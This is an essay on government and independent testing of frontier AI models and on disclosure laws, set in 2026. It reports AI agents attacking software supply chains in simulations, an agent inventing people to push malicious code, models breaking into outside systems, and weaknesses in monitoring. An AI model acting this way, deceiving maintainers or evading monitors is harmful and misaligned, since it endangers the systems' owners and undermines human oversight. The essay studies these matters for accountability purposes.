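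This time the institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the outside world, so the agent's commands had no real effects. It again turned off the cyber classifiers. Astra attacked in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). That is more than four times the 6.3% rate that the German firm ctsd gives for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

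OpenAI and the institute could both be right. Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary office and coding work but worse on a hacking problem, where its greater skill gives it more ways to attack. OpenAI's customers also use Astra with classifiers and monitoring in place. And Astra may sometimes have recognised that the test was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat misbehaviour in such cases as important evidence, because a model's stated belief that nothing is real may be an excuse.

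The institute tested Astra before its release, so it probably had at least preliminary results by 3 September. It is unclear whether OpenAI had them when it finished its system card. Either way, for 25 days customers could read the company's claim about Astra's alignment but not the institute's contrary evidence. That evidence could have helped people decide at launch whether to let Astra act unsupervised on their systems.

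OpenAI qualified its claims on 9 September, before the institute published its report, by adding a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. But the card's change log lists no revision in response to the report. The entry for 29 September, the day after the report, adds an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI must have been preparing that product for some time and may have considered the institute's results privately, but there is no visible sign that publication affected the launch.

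### Washington asks to go first

In 2024 the institute had missed some models because the companies had not arranged access in time. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly helped stop the US institute's public reports in June. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

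A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy has a real security justification, since a model that finds software flaws is most useful to the defenders who get it first. But the same reasoning applies to British hospitals and banks, which often run the same software.

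Reports connected the request with several models, but the evidence differs from one to the next.

- **Claude Mythos 5.1:** Anthropic did not give this model to the UK institute, and announced that it was available only to a set of American organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible.
- **Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna:** The companies launched these on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked them to the request, but neither company answered the publication's questions before it went to press.
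- **GPT-6 Astra:** The institute tested this model before its release at the start of the month.

Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged earlier in September that it did not have Anthropic's latest model, Mythos 5.1. He said the institute still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers".

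The request concerned the order of testing, so the UK institute could still have examined a model before its release. But a company with a launch date might have had only a few days left for it after the American review, or none. It had been unclear whether the "trusted partners" in President Trump's June order could include foreign governments. In September the White House was in effect treating the UK institute as a partner, but one that had to wait until the American review was finished.

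None of the reports describes a legal basis for the request, but the administration may not have needed one. After the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had good reason to comply.

The delay could also hurt the public, because only the UK institute was still publishing reports devoted to American models. If only the US government tested a model before release, the public might get no independent government account of its dangers at launch.

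The reported reversal came on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, relayed a Daily Telegraph report that the administration had dropped its objection to developers sharing models with the institute before release. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Reuters did not report why the administration changed its mind, whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1, or what would stop the White House from making the same request again.

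The institute had special access to at least one newer model before the end of the year. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which presumably required OpenAI's help. Both models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, which simulates a business network. Its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in, as they had in earlier ranges, so the result is better evidence of how the models might perform against a real company.

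### The law that did not arrive

British ministers have not given the institute a legal right to test models. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in its first King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws. Ministers planned a bill that would have required companies to hand over their models for testing, but delayed it.

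In October 2025 a parliamentary question asked the government to assess how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in writing that the institute tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers, but he gave no assessment of a mandatory system.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 covered cybersecurity, digital identity, facial recognition and other technology policy but included no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Keir Starmer was prime minister at the time, and Andy Burnham had replaced him by September. Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations two days before Politico reported the American request.

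The UK has since shown signs of taking a tougher line. On the day of the reported reversal, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed reports that the government was preparing to push for stronger AI security and international regulation. The next day, the institute published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them. None of this obliges a company to hand over a model, and the government does not appear to have introduced an AI bill by early December.

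A testing law might not have settled the September dispute. Anthropic would have faced a British legal duty that conflicted with an American request, and it might have chosen to keep Mythos 5.1 out of Britain. But the law would have given ministers a firmer basis for access than goodwill, since a company that refused would have had to break the law or give up the British market. The duty to hand over a model would not by itself have let the institute publish its findings or stop a release.

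### A committee asks for a meeting

Members of Parliament had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite until that week. The date offered fell during the party conference recess, when members would be away. In the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He described the meeting as central to the committee's inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, asked for a reply by 15 September, and sent a copy to Narayan.

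The institute posted no reply on its blog in the weeks that followed, though it may have answered the committee directly. The delay may also have an innocent explanation, because the July incident had given the institute a lot of extra work and Koopman reported that several staff had been off work with stress.

Still, published reports could not give the committee what it was asking for. Its members could read about Mythos 5 and, later in September, Astra. In a meeting, they could also have asked which models the institute had not received, what it had told the companies before release, and whether anyone had prevented it from publishing.

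## Two comparisons: an outside reviewer that publishes and laws that require disclosure

The institutes have no legal power over developers and no publicly known right to publish what they find. METR, the nonprofit that evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, has no legal power either, but in 2026 it published critical reviews of Anthropic's safety claims and explained how much control Anthropic had over the text. Laws in California, New York and the European Union compel disclosure, though they let developers give much of the information to officials in confidence.

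### What METR read and what it concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, is the company's own account of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. It disclosed that 133 million contractor exchanges had run over eleven months with Anthropic's bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

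Anthropic's case on misalignment is a chain of four claims. Its models are unlikely to hide strong abilities from testers. The expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. If a model did behave dangerously, monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm.

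METR published its review of this argument on 20 October, 67 days after the report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public version. They described their review as "relatively lightweight".

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The disagreement about reasons may matter more than the agreement about the rating, because limited ability becomes less reassuring with each stronger model.

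They also wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learn from this that anyone relying on the public report would have been too optimistic, though they don't learn what the examples were. This gives very little help to a model or an attacker looking for a gap in the monitoring.

Anthropic chose what to remove from the public report and had the right to redact or veto METR's review. It used neither power over the review, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. A reviewer who knows that the company holds a veto may still write more cautiously from the start, and outsiders could not detect this.

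In an earlier pilot, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check on secrecy because an outsider who has seen the withheld text can object if the company is hiding something only because it is embarrassing.

### How METR's terms changed

The terms varied a good deal within about two months.

| Published in 2026 | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
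|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Mainly scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit a summary that METR then approved |
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
| 5 November, on AI's effect on the pace of research | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

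A private body can sometimes get access to a model when a government cannot. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well it could do AI research, although the UK institute did not have the model. But METR examined only that subject, under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary before publishing it in its system card.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company comes close to describing a recipient that stands in for the public. It says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot share everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore get deep access and pass on evidence and "reasoned conclusions". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent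 chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto what the six METR evaluators published, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that the company could still require redactions.

Anthropic redacted much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, so the public got a credible verdict but not most of the evidence behind it. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

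Even so, a reviewer on these terms can correct a misleading impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may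 well have been accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below two, and correcting that impression took someone who had seen both versions.

Outside review has also changed what the company found and wrote. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR published its original review and an updated version together in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

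In August, preparing to share test transcripts with METR led Anthropic to find a set that its own search had missed. Those transcripts led Anthropic, rather than METR, to a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real outside system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

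METR can examine a company only with that company's consent, though, and Anthropic could end the arrangement or choose a more lenient evaluator. More fundamentally, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for "auditing" to mean much. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so experts need to debate the evidence publicly, which a trusted reviewer's private judgement doesn't allow. This objection is weaker for hacking, where a tester can at least show that a model broke into a network.

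### The OpenAI dismissals

Reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. By 2 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation.

On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no more specifics, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

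Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further details. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers wrote in their joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

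These accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce a real rule because it dislikes what an evaluator is learning. Outsiders haven't seen the rules or the messages. METR had already published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dismissals did not suppress that report.

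The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The three feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. An engineer who is unsure what they are allowed to share will probably answer an evaluator's questions more narrowly. Testers from a government institute could get narrower answers too, and they also need staff to tell them where to look.

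### California: a published summary and a confidential file

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed at frontier AI safety. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

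Under the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, review it every year, and follow it. Before or when it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

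That deadline would have mattered in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released 22 days before publishing a model card. The act defines deployment as making a model available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google might have invoked that exception for its "experimental" release, but the argument would have been strained for a product offered to hundreds of millions of people.

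Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's public-records law does not cover these reports. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents each year, much like the pooled results in the UK institute's Trends Report.

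The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's deception of its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Mythos 5 agent that invented people to push malicious code in July would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived a software maintainer rather than Anthropic.

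Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the California act doesn't require them to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society. But they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate for the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something.

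The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include missing a report, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow its own framework. Goodwin (2025) also lists whistleblower protection among the act's main provisions. This protection covers employees responsible for managing these risks who report certain serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. The provision does not mention private evaluators, so it would probably not by itself have protected Korbak's conversations with METR.

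Federal legislation could still displace state disclosure laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law, although the company had supported SB 53.

### New York: a law that starts in January 2027

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has duties under it.

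Large developers will have to publish a framework and a transparency report much like California's, with similar grounds for redaction. They will report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will also receive confidential summaries of risks from internal use and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

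The legislature's original bill would have gone further. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million. The amendments removed the prohibition, the part that might have kept a dangerous model off the market.

### The European Union: more for officials, less for the public

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to fall into this category.

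Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They must also prepare technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the office on demand. The act itself requires them to publish only a summary of the training content, from which readers cannot tell whether a model can break into a network.

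The code of practice for general-purpose models details the law's requirements. It is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a report on its risks, test results and safeguards. They can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they act in good faith and supply an interim one.

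The office receives this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. That exception might cover a finding from a classified American review of the kind Executive Order 14409 provides for.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company could therefore give the office everything, decide that no public summary was necessary, and argue that it had kept to the code.

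The Commission has powers that neither institute has. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million in California.

### One finding, two weeks before release

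Northgate, the imaginary company whose biology filter leaked, is about to release another model. Fourteen days before the launch, testers find that, with its filters off, the model can take over a defended company network in four of ten attempts. They also find that a patient customer could get past the cyber filter in about a day. Northgate sells in all the relevant jurisdictions, is large enough for every law to apply to it, and has signed the European code.

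| Route | Who learns before release | What follows at release | What may come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement with an institute | Testers, Northgate and any officials the institute briefs | Nothing, unless Northgate or the institute chooses to publish | A public report, with no known deadline |
| Outside review on METR's November terms | Reviewers and Northgate | Nothing that the terms require on that day | Published conclusions, with evidence Northgate may redact |
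| SB 53 | Nobody outside, as far as the act requires | A public summary by Northgate, if the finding counts as a catastrophic risk result | An investigation by the attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, with higher penalties for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Possibly the AI Office, if it asks | A report to the AI Office, in full or interim form | A public summary if necessary, or an order to fix or withdraw the model |

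An access agreement or an outside review gives independent experts the finding two weeks before launch, which none of the laws guarantees. If the testers work for the UK institute, they can also bring in the National Cyber Security Centre, which can warn hospitals. An outside reviewer has no comparable way to warn operators discreetly, and publishing the finding before Northgate repairs the filter might help criminals.

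On launch day only California's law guarantees the public anything, and it has a large gap. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Hacking counts only if the model also acts without meaningful human oversight. Northgate could argue that its finding concerns criminals who would direct the model themselves and do less damage than the act's threshold. It could also argue that a government test falls outside the assessments it made under its own framework, though it would still have to summarise how far third-party evaluators took part.

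If Northgate accepts that the finding counts, it might write that "testing identified elevated cyber capabilities, which we have addressed with additional safeguards". That sentence summarises a result and may satisfy the act. But if Northgate had not fixed the filter, the sentence could be materially misleading, and the attorney general could demand the evidence. Under an access agreement alone, nobody outside Northgate and the government could compare the sentence with what the testers found.

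In Europe, the AI Office should get a much fuller account. Northgate would have to describe its evaluation and explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. The code also calls for any available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If the institute's written report counts as one of these, a confidentiality clause in the access agreement could keep it from the AI Office, although Northgate would still have to report the risk.

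If Northgate released the model that December, New York would receive no information under its own law, but a customer there could read the summary published for California.

### What legal force adds

The main benefit of these laws is that disclosure no longer depends on goodwill. In 2025, Google could publish its model card late and lose only some credibility. A developer in California now risks a penalty for doing the same, and it also breaks the law if it violates its own framework. Thresholds like those the companies promised in Seoul are therefore legally enforceable for the first time, although each company still writes its own. Because developers must keep redacted text, investigators can look for it years later, when a court or a legislature may want to know what the company knew.

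European law also gives regulators the power to act on a finding. The AI Office can demand more information than Northgate volunteered, and the Commission can keep a model off the European market. The US government did something similar with Fable 5, but it used export controls written for another purpose and gave no public reasons.

Although the law requires disclosure in all three places, the most informative documents go to officials, and the public gets a summary that the company wrote. A regulator that receives a full model report therefore stands in for the public, as the UK institute does. It has better access and more power than the institute, but no general duty to pass on what it reads. Of the routes that Northgate's finding could take, only the published outside review is sure to give the public an account written by someone other than Northgate, and Northgate could have declined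 to allow that review.

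## Can a body without legal powers stand in for the public?

The answers to the five questions are very uneven across the main cases since 2024. Delays in the table are measured from the model's release unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Who was told | Access | Time before release | What became public | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Anthropic, both institutes | Company's interface, for a limited period | Unknown | Named joint report after 28 days, without the British biology results | Advise, publish |
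| o1, 2024 | OpenAI, both institutes, US security agencies | Early version without some planned protections | Unknown | Named joint report after 13 days, without the British biology results | Advise, publish |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Google, UK institute; US institute unknown | Unknown | None | Google's admission, after five months, that the UK institute got it late | Advise after release |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI, both institutes | Some protections removed, prototypes of safeguards | About two months for the UK institute | OpenAI's own accounts | Advise; OpenAI made repairs |
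| More than 30 models in the Trends Report, 2025 | UK institute; developers' share unknown | Varied | Varied | Pooled results | Advise ministers and companies |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's partners, both institutes, some US agencies | Restricted model | No general release | British cyber results six days after the announcement; a few US scores in July | Warn defenders |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, testers from both governments | Attacks on safeguards; the British test was brief | Unknown | A short disclosure by Anthropic at launch | Advise |
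| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Both institutes | Public version, no agreement | None | Named joint report after seven days | Warn defenders |
| Mythos 5 incident, July 2026 | UK institute, then GitHub and affected users | Cyber classifiers off, open internet | None | Named report seven days after the alert | Stop the test, warn, publish |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK institute; unclear when OpenAI learned | Cyber classifiers off, simulation | Unknown | Named critical report after 25 days | Advise, publish |
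| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR, probably US officials | None for the UK institute | None for the UK institute | The UK institute's director acknowledged not having it | Ask for the model |

No institute could have delayed any of these models. Testers saw what the developer chose to show them, except with Kimi K3, which anyone could use. In September 2026, the White House reportedly also had a say in what testers saw. Outsiders still don't know exactly how long most of the tests lasted. The public did not have an institute's own findings on the day any of these models went on sale.

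The cases differ most in who wrote the public account. Deep access did not always keep testers from publishing. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 and Astra with cyber classifiers switched off, and it published adverse findings about both by name. ChatGPT Agent's testers also had unusually deep access but published almost nothing themselves, so in that case the company may have traded access for silence. The two institutes dealt with the same companies in 2026 and published very different amounts, which suggests that instructions from their governments matter more than the companies' terms.

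### Arguments for relying on an institute

Some knowledge should stay private. In spring 2026, staff at the UK institute got a chatbot to produce a step-by-step recipe for anthrax, according to a New York Times article that The Star carried. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Hardly anyone needs the recipe, but it is less clear that the name should have been withheld. Withholding it kept imitators from knowing which chatbot to try, but it also spared the company any questions. The same article reports that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, so the name would probably have helped criminals little.

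Most people could not judge a test result even if they saw it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson can rationally believe something without having evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. On this view, a hospital manager who cannot read the transcript of a simulated attack may sensibly take the UK institute's word for what it shows.

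But this kind of deference requires an expert opinion, and an institute that publishes nothing hasn't given one. The manager may be sure that the testers know whether the model is dangerous and still have no idea whether it is. Hardwig also allowed laypeople to refuse to defer when an expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is giving in to social pressure. He thought these suspicions mattered less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments, but they can't do that when an institute withholds its evidence from them too. The Federation of American Scientists has a similar worry about the classified American process, which it says leaves people to rely on "institutional faith". Hardwig also confined his argument to claims for which there is evidence. That includes claims about how likely a model is to help an attacker, but whether the benefits justify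 the risk is partly a matter of values, on which testers have no special authority.

Testers may get better access through confidential agreements than through legal compulsion. A company facing a legal demand has reason to hand over the minimum, whereas OpenAI voluntarily gave testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards in 2025. Even so, The Star reports that the UK institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testers who don't know what is in the training data will find it very hard to tell whether a model has dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw. METR, meanwhile, got "employee-like access" to Anthropic and could still publish its main conclusions.

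A law could also set a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British protection.

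The best evidence for private testing is that companies have fixed what the testers found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Testers may need to keep a fault secret until the company has fixed it, but the repair doesn't require secrecy after that. Permanent secrecy mainly benefits a company that has decided not to fix a fault.

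Unlike METR, the institutes belong to elected governments. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that this was a job for democratic institutions. That is a good reason to want public testers as well as private ones. But voters can judge ministers only on what they know, and both governments have withheld basic facts about the testing.

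### Arguments against

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can refuse approval. It compared the voluntary system to testing a drug against standards set by the manufacturer alone, with no regulator able to reject it. By July 2026 it credited the UK institute with world-class technical capacity but described it as disconnected from regulatory action. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene over harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

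"Only meaningful" is too strong, since companies have fixed faults without any such threat. The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued in 2024 that tests of a model cannot establish whether the products built on it are safe in use. If so, the tests are weak grounds for banning a model. The power to demand access to a model and publish what testers found would require much less certainty than the power to block its release.

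An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to soften its report on the last one. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current testing practices suit companies better than they suit regulators or the public. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The record from 2026 is more encouraging. After its adverse report on Astra, the AI Security Institute published tests of Astra and its successor with their cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI evidently did not end its access. As with METR, though, outsiders could not tell if the institute censored itself.

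Governments can order their own testers to stay silent, as White House officials reportedly did in June 2026. Elected officials arguably should control what a public body publishes, and these officials had plausible security concerns. But they never announced or publicly defended the order, so voters had little chance to judge it. No similar order has come to light in Britain, although an institute inside a government department would have little protection against one.

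People also can't ask about a test they have never heard of. Secrecy before a launch is defensible, but in January 2026 the British government was still refusing to confirm tests of models that were already public.

Hearing that a government has tested a model can reassure people without informing them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the Trends Report, credited the institute with helping to fix vulnerabilities before systems are "widely used", but the Trends Report names no models. The Washington think tank CEPA goes further in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, saying that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. OpenAI, however, describes more than a dozen reports of weaknesses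 across two products, from months of work that continued through both releases.

The government's announcement warned that the Trends Report was not an assessment of real-world risks. But a customer who read only Google's statement that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 would have seen neither that warning nor a date for the test.

### Authorised by whom, answerable to whom

Political theorists have argued for decades about what entitles one party to act for another, usually starting from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The book defines representing as making people "present again" where they are absent, and distinguishes several meanings of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises.

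Representation in the formal sense consists of authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the position, such as an election. Accountability is the ability of the represented to punish the representative or get a response. Neither measures how well the representative behaves, so Pitkin treated acting in people's interests as a separate, substantive kind of representation. She also described symbolic representation, which depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them.

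The UK institute has indirect authorisation from voters. They elect Parliament, a government with a majority there created the institute, and ministers answer to Parliament for it. Most of the civil service gets its authority in roughly the same way. Accountability is weaker, because although Members of Parliament could punish a minister for a badly run institute, they often lack the information to judge how well it is run. Examples include the unanswered question of January 2026 and the committee's long wait for a meeting.

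In one way, authorisation is more direct in the United States than in Britain, because voters choose the president whose officials control the institute. But the institute exists by executive decision, without a vote in Congress. Accountability is also weaker, and Americans can't vote against a president over test results, thresholds or rulebooks they have never seen.

Both chains also stop at a national border. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish a "delegation" model of accountability, in which the powerful answer to the people who gave them power, from a "participation" model, in which they answer to the people they affect. A hospital in Peru may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, but Peruvians delegated nothing to either institute. The US institute answers to Americans at best, although American models can affect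 almost everyone.

Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, takes a more generous view of accountability. She argues that if representatives already want what the people they represent want, choosing the right representatives works better than watching and punishing them. The UK institute fits this model fairly well. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and its chair sold his stake in Anthropic.

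Even on this model, trusted representatives owe people an explanation of what they did and why. One of Mansbridge's examples is the written opinions of the US Supreme Court, whose judges voters cannot remove. The UK institute gives such explanations for some models, but the US institute has not given one devoted to an American model since 2024. Without an explanation, the arrangement is closer to symbolic representation, in which people accept an institute as their protector while knowing very little about what it does.

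### Acting for people who cannot act for themselves

Pitkin's formal tests suit people who could, at least in principle, dismiss their representative. Jennifer Rubenstein's *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007) starts with people who are too weak to punish those with power over them. It proposes a "second-best" arrangement called surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts on their behalf.

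Dania (2021), in *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space*, explains that a surrogate can take over any of the three stages of accountability: setting a standard, obtaining information about whether the powerful party has met it, and imposing a sanction if it hasn't. In one of Rubenstein's examples, aid recipients can't punish a charity that fails them, but its donors can. The test of a surrogate is how closely its actions match what the people it replaces would have done.

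| Stage | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Has published its view of the practices developers most urgently need, which binds nobody | Has no guaranteed part in setting the classified threshold, which the NSA director controls |
| Obtaining information | Strong when companies share their models, but missed at least two important ones before release | Strong, with classified testing and other agencies' experts |
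| Imposing sanctions | Can embarrass a company by publishing | None of its own, though its parent department can restrict exports |

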